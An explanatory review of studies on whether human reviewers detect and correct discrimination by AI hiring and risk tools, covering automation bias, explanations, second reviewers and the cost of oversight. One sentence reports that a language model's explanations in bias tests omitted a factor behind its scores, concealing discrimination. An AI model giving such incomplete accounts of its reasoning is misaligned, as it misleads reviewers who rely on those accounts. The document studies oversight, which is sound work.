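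Participants could recognise a pattern if it was large and familiar. In the first study, equal numbers of men and women deserved a rise, but the panel gave one to 75% of men and 25% of women. By the sample-size formula, detecting a gap that large requires only 12 people per group, and participants saw 128 of each. The second study repeated this design and asked participants to rate the panel from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no bias and higher numbers meant bias against women. Their average rating was 3.0. Another group saw the same pattern reversed, with women favoured, and gave an average rating of 1.6, which shows that they noticed the direction of the bias but judged it to be much weaker, although it was equally strong.

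Participants were far worse at noticing a pattern they had no reason to expect. In the fourth study, the panel assigned trainees to two departments with equal pay and reputation. When it made a mistake, it always sent women to one department and men to the other. Participants spotted individual mistakes better than in the pay studies, with a sensitivity of 2.18. But when they rated how often women were wrongly sent to each department, on a scale from 0 to 6, the average was 2.95 for the department where this happened and 2.94 for the one where it never did.

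The researchers had asked these participants to look for erroneous placements rather than bias, and neither department was worse, so they had little reason to compare the sexes. A recruiter told to correct the tool's mistakes is in a similar position. AI systems can also produce unfamiliar patterns of bias. Tests of language models have found preferences for men in one setting and for women in another, and a recruiter who expects only the traditional bias may overlook the opposite one.

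These online experiments concerned only sex discrimination, and the participants were white, mostly untrained, and from English-speaking countries. Professional recruiters might do better, though the files they review are harder to judge than three scores.

### Should the reviewer see the protected characteristic?

A recruiter who cannot see whether applicants are men or women cannot keep a tally by sex or recognise that a career gap was maternity leave, but seeing this information may let personal prejudice influence the review.

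Even well-meaning reviewers may apply different standards to men and women. In the study where the panel's mistakes had nothing to do with sex, participants were slightly more likely to object when it refused a woman or rewarded a man than when it rewarded a woman or refused a man. The employee's sex had no significant effect on how well they told just decisions from unjust ones. Jakob and colleagues always showed the employee's sex, so their results cannot establish how people would perform without it, but they suggest that seeing it changes whose cases a reviewer questions. A recruiter who overturned women's rejections more readily than those of equally qualified men could create a new case of direct discrimination.

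A much larger effect was that participants objected more readily to refusals than to undeserved rises. This was probably generosity, because people who made the pay decisions themselves also tended to grant rises when in doubt. A recruiter with the same tendency would overturn some rejections of women but rarely object to men the tool had wrongly favoured. If the number of interview places is fixed, those men keep places that better applicants should have had.

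Hiding a characteristic is also difficult, because a recruiter can pick up the same clues that let language models infer ethnicity from nameless résumés. An employer can't simply show recruiters every characteristic either, because it often has no record of applicants' religion, disability or sexual orientation, and recruiters would have to guess. Where an employer may collect such data to look for bias, the AI Act limits access to authorised people under strict controls. Showing each applicant's ethnicity to every recruiter would be hard to reconcile with those controls.

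The employer can avoid much of the dilemma by dividing the work. The recruiter judges files without seeing the protected characteristic, and a monitor who has that data compares the totals but does not decide individual cases. The recruiter then loses some useful context. As a compromise, the recruiter could record a judgement before seeing the additional information, then give a reason for any change. Over time, these records could also expose the recruiter's own prejudice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts include recording decisions for this purpose.

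### What one case can reveal

A reviewer can see some discrimination, especially direct discrimination, in a single file. If a tool's explanation for a low score mentions an applicant's pregnancy, the recruiter can object without a sample of 770.

An absurd reason can be almost as informative. If a recruiter saw that a tool like Amazon's had lowered an applicant's score for playing in a women's football team, the recruiter would have good grounds to stop using the tool until someone had investigated, because the penalty has no plausible connection with the work.

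A factual mistake may also point to a wider problem. If the tool treats a foreign university degree as a school certificate, the recruiter can correct that applicant's score and ask how the tool scored everyone else with the same degree. The recruiter will notice the mistake only if they recognise the degree, which is more likely in a hospital that often hires nurses from abroad than in a firm that has never seen such a degree.

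The recruiter can sometimes create the missing comparison by changing the applicant's name and pronouns and rerunning the file. If the score consistently changes, the applicant's apparent sex affected it. This test cannot detect the career-gap rule, because the altered file still has the gap.

Most of these checks require the tool to give reasons for its output, but those reasons may omit a factor that influenced it. This happened with Claude 4 Sonnet in Karvonen and Marks's tests, where a recruiter who read only the model's explanations would have found no sign of discrimination.

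## Do reviewers correct biased recommendations?

A reviewer who cannot see a pattern of discrimination can still overrule individual recommendations, and this may reduce the bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. In experiments, reviewers have mostly passed on a tool's bias or added their own. But some child-welfare workers and recruiters have produced smaller differences between groups than their tools alone would have.

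### Two accounts of how review fails

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A recruiter may follow a system's bad advice, for example by rejecting a strong candidate because of a low score. The recruiter may also miss a problem because the system did not flag it, for example by never opening the files it ranked near the bottom.

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes or prefers. Suppose a recruiter thinks less of women than of equally able men. With pure automation bias, the recruiter would accept every recommendation, so the decisions would be as fair or as biased as the tool's. With selective adherence, the recruiter would accept the tool's rejections of women but question its rejections of men, and would discriminate even if the tool were fair.

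Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested both accounts in three Dutch experiments. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt the advice. People did not rely more on the algorithm than on the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This selective adherence may therefore be a problem with advice in general.

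The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants tested before the scandal.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to estimate the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Seeing a risk score led participants to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Participants also predicted less accurately than the risk tool alone, and were poor at judging its accuracy or their own.

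### An experiment with hiring and banking professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, studied 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants" so that the professionals would be choosing between real people. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and decided how much they would repay a lender whose 100 points had grown to 300. The professionals then chose whom to hire for the adding task or whom to lend to, and earned more if they chose well.

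The researchers trained two types of model to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models used the same information except gender and nationality. The generic models were about 91% accurate for hiring and 92% for lending, compared with 84.5% for both fair models. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate final test.

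Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each characteristic. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

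Participants mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Hiring professionals with the generic AI chose people who completed 59.9 sums on average, about the same as the 59.1 for professionals without any AI. The AI's own choices completed 64.8.

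This looks more like algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful advice from a machine, than automation bias. Yet the generic AI, despite its weak influence, changed how participants treated the groups. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The generic AI strengthened the preference for Germans, mainly because Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians without AI, now favoured Germans too. The fair AI did not change German participants' preference for Germans.

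The two publications on this experiment differ on gender. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), concludes that the preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. In the official report's detailed analysis, both AIs reduced the preference for women, but the generic AI produced a bias against women only among male participants. Across all participants, a tool biased towards men partly offset reviewers who favoured women. An employer that looked only at the totals could mistake this for an improvement in the tool.

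Participants' choices also reflected the preferences they had stated beforehand. The more strongly someone preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this relationship was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory that even a fair AI could make discrimination more precise, but the results did not support it. According to this theory, a recruiter who prefers men may misjudge applicants and hire a better woman by accident, whereas accurate grades would show how much quality the recruiter must give up to hire a man.

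They also give only limited support to selective adherence. The researchers conclude in the conference paper that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But if people had mainly used the AI to justify what they already wanted, their preferences should have mattered more with its advice than without it. It seems more likely that the AI's influence and the reviewers' preferences added together.

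The experiment has important limits. "Fair" meant only that the model did not receive gender or nationality, and its other inputs could still act as proxies. Employers also rarely warn recruiters that their software discriminates, as the experiment did. In one respect this makes the result more worrying, because even with the warning, participants followed the generic AI as often as the "fair" one and rated the two as equally fair.

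The stakes were also small. The AI's better choices would have earned a hiring professional about €0.84 more, and a banker with the generic AI about €0.43 more. Neither would work with the person they chose or answer to anyone for the decision. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports this for reviewers who have a few facts about each applicant and cannot find out more, but some reviewers know more or can investigate further.

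### Screening résumés with biased advice

In a University of Washington study, people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose and identify participants who were not paying attention.

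Each participant first chose without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control how biased they were. They based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, and also reversed it so that the AI favoured the non-white candidates. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

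Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either both white men and one of the others, or one white man and both of the others. The table shows how often white men were the majority of those chosen for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
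| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preference almost exactly. The same people showed almost no preference when they chose without the AI. If 75% of shortlists contain both white candidates and one of the two non-white candidates, and the other 25% contain both non-white candidates and one white candidate, then 87.5% of white candidates and 62.5% of non-white candidates get an interview. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.71, which is below the US four-fifths threshold.

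Participants resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people resist a bias more when they recognise it. Some participants said that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. When the severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, for example by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants' choices changed by 4 percentage points on average. When it went against the stereotype, they changed by 49 points. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

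Following the AI was defensible in any one case, because all four main candidates were equally qualified and the advice broke a tie. A reviewer who knew that a rejected candidate was clearly better might have resisted. This may also explain much of the difference from the European experiment, where participants had just written down their own preferences and compared two people on six short facts. The American participants had more to read, a strict time limit and no obvious reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another.

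These choices did not affect anyone's employment. The résumés were AI-generated, the candidates were all men, and most participants had little or no experience of hiring. The researchers analysed 1,526 of 2,300 trials. They excluded 345 because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, and the other 429 because of an error in some of the simulated recommendations. The study is strong evidence that a biased recommendation between equally qualified candidates can influence a hurried reviewer, but weaker evidence about how a professional recruiter would treat a plainly bad recommendation.

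### Child-welfare workers who overruled a tool

The best-known evidence that reviewers can override a tool comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a worker decides whether to open an investigation ("screen in" the case). Since 2016 the worker has also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to estimate the risk that the child will later enter foster care.

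For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores, which let researchers test the workers' judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with corrected ones. It found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

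These errors came from a computing fault rather than bias against a group, so the result does not establish that workers can spot discrimination. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at race, and found that workers' willingness to follow the tool did not differ in a way that would have compounded earlier racial injustice. Green and Chen's online participants, by contrast, had responded to scores in a way that compounded such injustice.

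Cheng and colleagues (2022) addressed racial disparities directly in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* after the county supplied corrected data. The table gives the share of children screened in, excluding cases in which workers had no choice. The "Tool alone" figures are calculated as if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk.

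| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers using the tool made decisions with a much smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. In interviews, they told Cheng and colleagues that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. For instance, they knew what the caller had alleged, while the tool relied on administrative records.

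But the gap was nearly as small before the county began using the tool. The workers therefore kept the tool from widening the disparity, but combining the two did not reduce it much. The size of the improvement also depends on the hypothetical "tool alone" policy used for comparison. If the county had investigated only children in the tool's highest risk band, the gap would have been 11.7 points.

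A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children, since some who need protection may go without an investigation. Stapleton and colleagues checked decisions against later foster care placements. By that measure, the tool alone would have been right for 48.4% of children, and workers using the tool were right for 50.4%. The ranking was reversed in the original data, so the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. Foster care placement is also an imperfect standard, because an investigation can itself lead to a placement.

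Workers can also learn from a tool. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The workers told the researchers that they wanted greater equality, so the same score might have less effect in an office where staff did not.

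### Recruiters, an algorithm and both together

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies real recruitment for 58,765 jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves.

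For each way of working, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women contacted by the share of men contacted. A ratio of 1 means that women and men in the database were equally likely to be contacted. For the AI alone, they calculated the ratio as if Jobindex had automatically contacted the highest-ranked candidates.

| Way of choosing | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
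| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list and then searched | 0.85 |

When recruiters used the AI's list, the ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from it and 0.88 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. They therefore chose a more balanced group from the list than its ranking would have produced. With the list, the ratio also rose as recruiters examined candidates more closely, from 0.73 for the CVs they saw in search results to 0.78 for those they opened and 0.85 for the people they contacted.

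It is harder to show that the AI's list made recruiters fairer. Recruiters chose when to use it, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and, by a rough calculation that counts every job equally, about 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. The jobs where recruiters used the list may therefore have been somewhat more favourable to women from the start, which could explain much of the 0.04 advantage of the combined approach over recruiters alone. The paper also gives that advantage as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.

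The comparison between recruiters and the AI alone is more convincing because the difference is larger. But the ratios compare all women and men in the database rather than people equally qualified for each job, so they cannot show how much of the gap was discrimination. In electrical work, where 81% of the CVs belonged to men, the ratio was 0.59 even among candidates in that field, compared with 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women.

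Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, which makes a deliberate preference for women less likely, though other details in a CV can reveal a person's sex. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse list, consciously or not, but could not determine how seeing the AI's candidates affected the later searches. Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired.

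### Judges with risk scores

Judges have more experience, information and authority than most reviewers, yet their record is mixed. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, release without a financial condition became the default, but judges could override it.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider risk scores changed how they set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. The effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. After allowing for different trends across the state's regions, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

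In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often, which widened the racial gap across the state. But judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This is close to what selective adherence predicts, although judges may also have known things about the defendants that were missing from the data.

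An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids some of these difficulties by randomizing whether the judge saw a risk assessment in each case. Imai and colleagues (2023) found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the assessment had little overall effect on decisions and did not noticeably change existing racial differences. It may have made decisions somewhat harsher for men relative to women.

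Judges sometimes depart from a tool's recommendation because they have a different aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. The tool gave young defendants higher risk scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges systematically treated them leniently. Judges have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. Someone who measured only how well the judges predicted reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake.

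### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies differ most clearly in whether reviewers had relevant information that the tool lacked. Allegheny's workers knew what callers had alleged, and Jobindex's recruiters could search for other candidates. In the European experiment, the professionals had essentially the same facts as the AI, so they had little basis for telling a good recommendation from a bad one. A recruiter who can phone a referee or ask about a career gap is better placed to judge a recommendation.

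Extra information can also allow prejudice to affect a reviewer's decision. A judge sees the defendant and hears arguments that a risk tool does not take into account, but may weigh this information differently depending on the defendant's race. The extra information helps only if it is relevant to the decision and the reviewer applies it evenly.

Experience alone seems to help less than one might expect. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with more hiring experience were better at resisting biased advice, and the European participants were professionals. In work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that Kaya and Bogers describe, experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, but benefited from a lower-quality one. One reading is that the weaker tool kept them paying attention.

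Recruiters and bankers also rarely find out whether an override was right. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A recruiter who never learns how rejected applicants would have performed can work for twenty years without getting better at judging when to override. At Jobindex, the ratio rose over the 27 months when recruiters used the AI's list, perhaps because they had learned its weaknesses. But the ratio for the AI's own recommendations in those jobs also rose, although nobody had retrained the system, so the candidates or the jobs may have changed.

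Incentives probably matter, but none of these studies tested them by giving some reviewers more reason than others to correct bias. A stronger incentive to choose well also doesn't necessarily favour equality. In the European experiment, the generic AI offered a larger financial gain than the fair one, so a participant who cared only about money would have had reason to follow the discriminatory advice. In interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Judges and child-welfare workers face another pressure, because the public is more likely to hear about a person they released or a child they left at home than about an unnecessary detention or investigation.

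Reviewers are also more likely to correct an error they can see. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which people relied less on biased hiring recommendations once they noticed the bias. Allegheny's workers could see that a score did not fit the child's circumstances. Yet the explicit warning in the European experiment had no measurable effect on how often people followed the AI. A general warning is much less useful than a visible mistake, because a recruiter who knows that a tool favours men still does not know which of its 12 recommendations are wrong.

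## What makes human review more effective?

A reviewer can fail for quite different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
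- Self-control: the overseer is alert and free enough to decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to overrule high rankings for applicants of colour.

The list is a definition, not an experimental finding, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough. It is most useful for working out why review fails in a particular office.

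### How ordinary offices undermine review

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Those managers' advisers had only formal power to change the outcome. Advisers also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, so permission to override would not have solved the problem by itself.

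Quotas limit what a reviewer can find out. A recruiter who has time to read 180 files a week at ten minutes each would have only three minutes per file if the quota were 600. That may be enough to notice a career gap but not to find out what the applicant did during it. Long, uneventful work also weakens self-control, because even a conscientious person's attention wanders.

Targets can change what staff are trying to achieve. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets put volume before accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review.

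Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect even without a target. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who appear weaker. An employer can reduce this conflict by giving the duties to different people.

Better information can help reviewers tell unfair outputs from fair ones, while more authority or less pressure mostly changes how readily they object. Reviewers may need both, since better detection doesn't help an adviser whose manager forbids overrides.

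### Explanations of individual scores

Many tools explain a score by showing how much each piece of information raised or lowered it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these explanations help people correct a biased tool. In the study, 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. In each set of ten applicants, the AI approved three of the five men and two of the five women. For some participants, the AI used the applicant's gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender.

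The explanations helped people notice direct bias but not proxy bias. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who did not, while approvals of men hardly changed. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise unfair predictions. Participants' measured accuracy rose only because the researchers had constructed data in which women repaid less often, but a bank that judged the explanations by accuracy would still have considered them a success.

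After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the AI approved women at only about 65% of the men's rate. Some participants in the proxy group also learned which colleges had mostly female students. Without explanations, this information did not significantly change the balance between men and women, even when it persuaded people that the AI was unfair. With explanations, people in the proxy group approved more women and treated men and women more equally. Practice may explain part of this improvement, since the warning always came after the first ten applicants, but people without explanations had the same practice and did not improve significantly.

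The two kinds of information therefore seem to work best together when bias operates through a proxy. For example, an employer whose tool lowers scores for career gaps should tell recruiters how the gaps relate to sex and also flag the applications in which a gap lowered the score.

Simple explanations can make bad AI advice more persuasive. The European Union's TechDispatch describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when an AI gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

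### Explanations of how fair the system is

An explanation can also describe how fair the whole system is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole. Each participant did this in three ways, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group it disadvantaged and how much each piece of information contributed. The researchers simulated the AI, which was right half the time, and generated the bias figures at random.

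For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole. The average gap was smallest with the chart, and they conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. But participants also judged the most cases with the chart, and judging more cases shrinks the gap by itself. Someone who decides by coin toss for four Black and four white candidates will often deny parole to three of one group and one of the other. With 16 candidates in each group, the shares will usually be closer. The table compares the study's results with the average gap from coin tosses.

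| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Average gap from coin tosses | 27 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |

The researchers concluded from an earlier simulation that the different numbers of cases would not significantly affect the results. The close match with coin tosses makes that conclusion hard to accept. The number of cases could also explain why the gap between men and women shrank from 23 to 19 to 12 points.

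The study's more promising result is that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. But the 45% is odd, because more than half of all denials must have been correct given that half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right in 60% of cases. The 45% average probably reflects participants who denied parole in few or none of their eight cases.

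The chart also had drawbacks. Participants' usability rating for the tool fell from 73 to 65 out of 100, and they correctly identified the direction of the bias only 60% of the time. Their agreement with the AI hardly changed. The idea deserves another test with equal numbers of cases, but this study is weak evidence that the chart improves detection.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

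A recruiter who has already seen a low score is more likely to notice weaknesses in the file. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers could judge a case before they see the AI's output, as some hospitals encourage radiologists to do.

Comparing a reviewer's first judgement with the AI's output reveals disagreements but does not settle them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right 90% of the time and doctors who are right 80% of the time. If the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated, the tool and the doctor disagree in 26% of cases, and the tool is right in 69% of those. A doctor who always kept their first judgement would make twice as many mistakes as the tool. The doctor therefore needs a specific reason to override the tool, such as a symptom that had not been entered into it.

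The recruiters Kaya and Bogers studied made their most gender-balanced selections after looking at the AI's list, so seeing the AI's choices first may not always be harmful.

A more radical option is to present evidence without a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment with sets of words, one group explored the evidence for and against a theme without receiving an answer from the AI. This group's criterion did not differ significantly from that of people who worked alone. A recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, or by 0.34 when it came with an explanation.

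The evidence-only design kept people's standards steady but did not make them significantly better at telling whether the theme was present. People also took 48.5 seconds per case with this design, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. In hiring, a biased tool could still influence the recruiter through the evidence it selects, for example by putting a career gap at the top of the page.

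### Training and feedback

Warnings alone did little in either the Joint Research Centre's experiment or the loan experiment. Practice with real mistakes looks more useful. The TechDispatch cites research in which people who encountered system failures during training later showed less automation bias. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, the system might propose an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the agency would record whether the official noticed.

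Practice with feedback may improve detection itself. Benk and Miller's participants judged ten sets of words with feedback and then ten without it. Sensitivity was higher in the second ten in every group, with or without AI help. But nobody practised without feedback, so the improvement may have come from repetition alone.

Planted cases can give recruiters feedback they rarely get from their ordinary work. Airport security software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed each one. An employer could similarly insert fictional applicants whom the tool has wrongly marked down.

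AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, because they could cause real mistakes in live use. In hiring, an employer that uses fictional applicants to introduce these errors could limit that risk by removing those applicants before anyone allocates interview places. A greater limitation is that recruiters would practise only on biases the employer already knows about.

### A second reviewer

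Two people can review a case in sequence, with the second checking the first one's decision, or separately, without seeing each other's decisions. Separate review takes more work, but it prevents the second person from deferring to the first.

The employer also has to decide whether one objection is enough to overturn an output. The table uses the average sensitivity and criterion from the pay-rise experiment by Jakob and colleagues. It assumes that 20 of 1,000 outputs are unfair and that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

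| Rule | Unfair outputs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15 | 160 | 9% |
| Two reviewers, either can object | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 11 | 26 | 30% |

Two reviewers have a combined sensitivity of about 2.1 under either rule, compared with 1.66 for one reviewer. Adding a separate second reviewer can therefore improve detection, and the choice of rule determines how readily the pair objects.

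Adding a second reviewer helps less if the reviewers share a blind spot. Two recruiters who see a career gap as a sign of low commitment will approve the same unfair rejections. A second reviewer with different experience may therefore help more.

### Written reasons for overrides

Having to explain a decision can make a reviewer more careful. But Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they cannot easily explain their reasons. If accepting a score takes one click and overriding it takes a five-minute form, a recruiter with a quota has a strong incentive to accept.

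Requiring reviewers to give reasons for overrides discourages them from objecting, but it does not always stop them. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. An employer could make the burden more even by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances. Requiring reasons mainly affects how readily reviewers object, and it helps them detect errors only if writing the reason leads them to recheck the evidence.

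### What review costs

The table gives the reading time for 1,000 job applications, assuming ten minutes for a full assessment and two minutes for a quick check of the AI's recommendation.

| Arrangement | Hours |
|---|---|
| One recruiter assesses every file without AI | 167 |
| One recruiter quickly checks every recommendation | 33 |
| One recruiter assesses every file, then takes a minute to compare the result with the AI's | 183 |
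| Two recruiters separately assess every file | 333 |

The quick check cuts the time needed by 80% but leaves the recruiter most dependent on the recommendation. Having the recruiter judge first takes longer than working without AI, so it makes sense only if seeing the AI's recommendation afterwards improves decisions. An employer that bought the tool to save time will be tempted to choose the quick check and present it as oversight.

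AESIA nevertheless recommends that a person validate each high-risk action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high, because a later correction may come too late to undo the harm. This is a sound objection to reviewing only completed decisions, but a large workload can lead reviewers to approve actions without properly examining them.

In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts who checked AI-graded answers preferred more selective approaches. Some looked for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade wrongly, and others concentrated on borderline grades. In hiring, concentrating on borderline cases would miss a woman whom the tool wrongly placed far below the cut-off. The workshops involved only 12 people and explored what reviewers wanted, so they cannot show that either approach catches more errors.

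Employers can also stop expecting the people who review individual cases to monitor fairness between groups. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns that task to a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, whose staff can have the system retrained or redesigned. Recruiters can then spend their time on what can be seen in an individual file.

### Letting software choose the cases

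Software can reduce reviewers' workload by sending them only some cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The system decides if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses among the answers if it contains several.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for a small group. If the set contains the right answer for 95% of 900 majority applicants but only 45% of 100 minority applicants, the average is still 90%. When the system gives a single wrong answer, no person reviews the case.

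*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a different kind of checker, which tests directly for bias. The checker scores each applicant twice, once with the real data and once with protected characteristics and known proxies set to the values of the favoured group. A large difference between the two scores moves the case up the list for human review.

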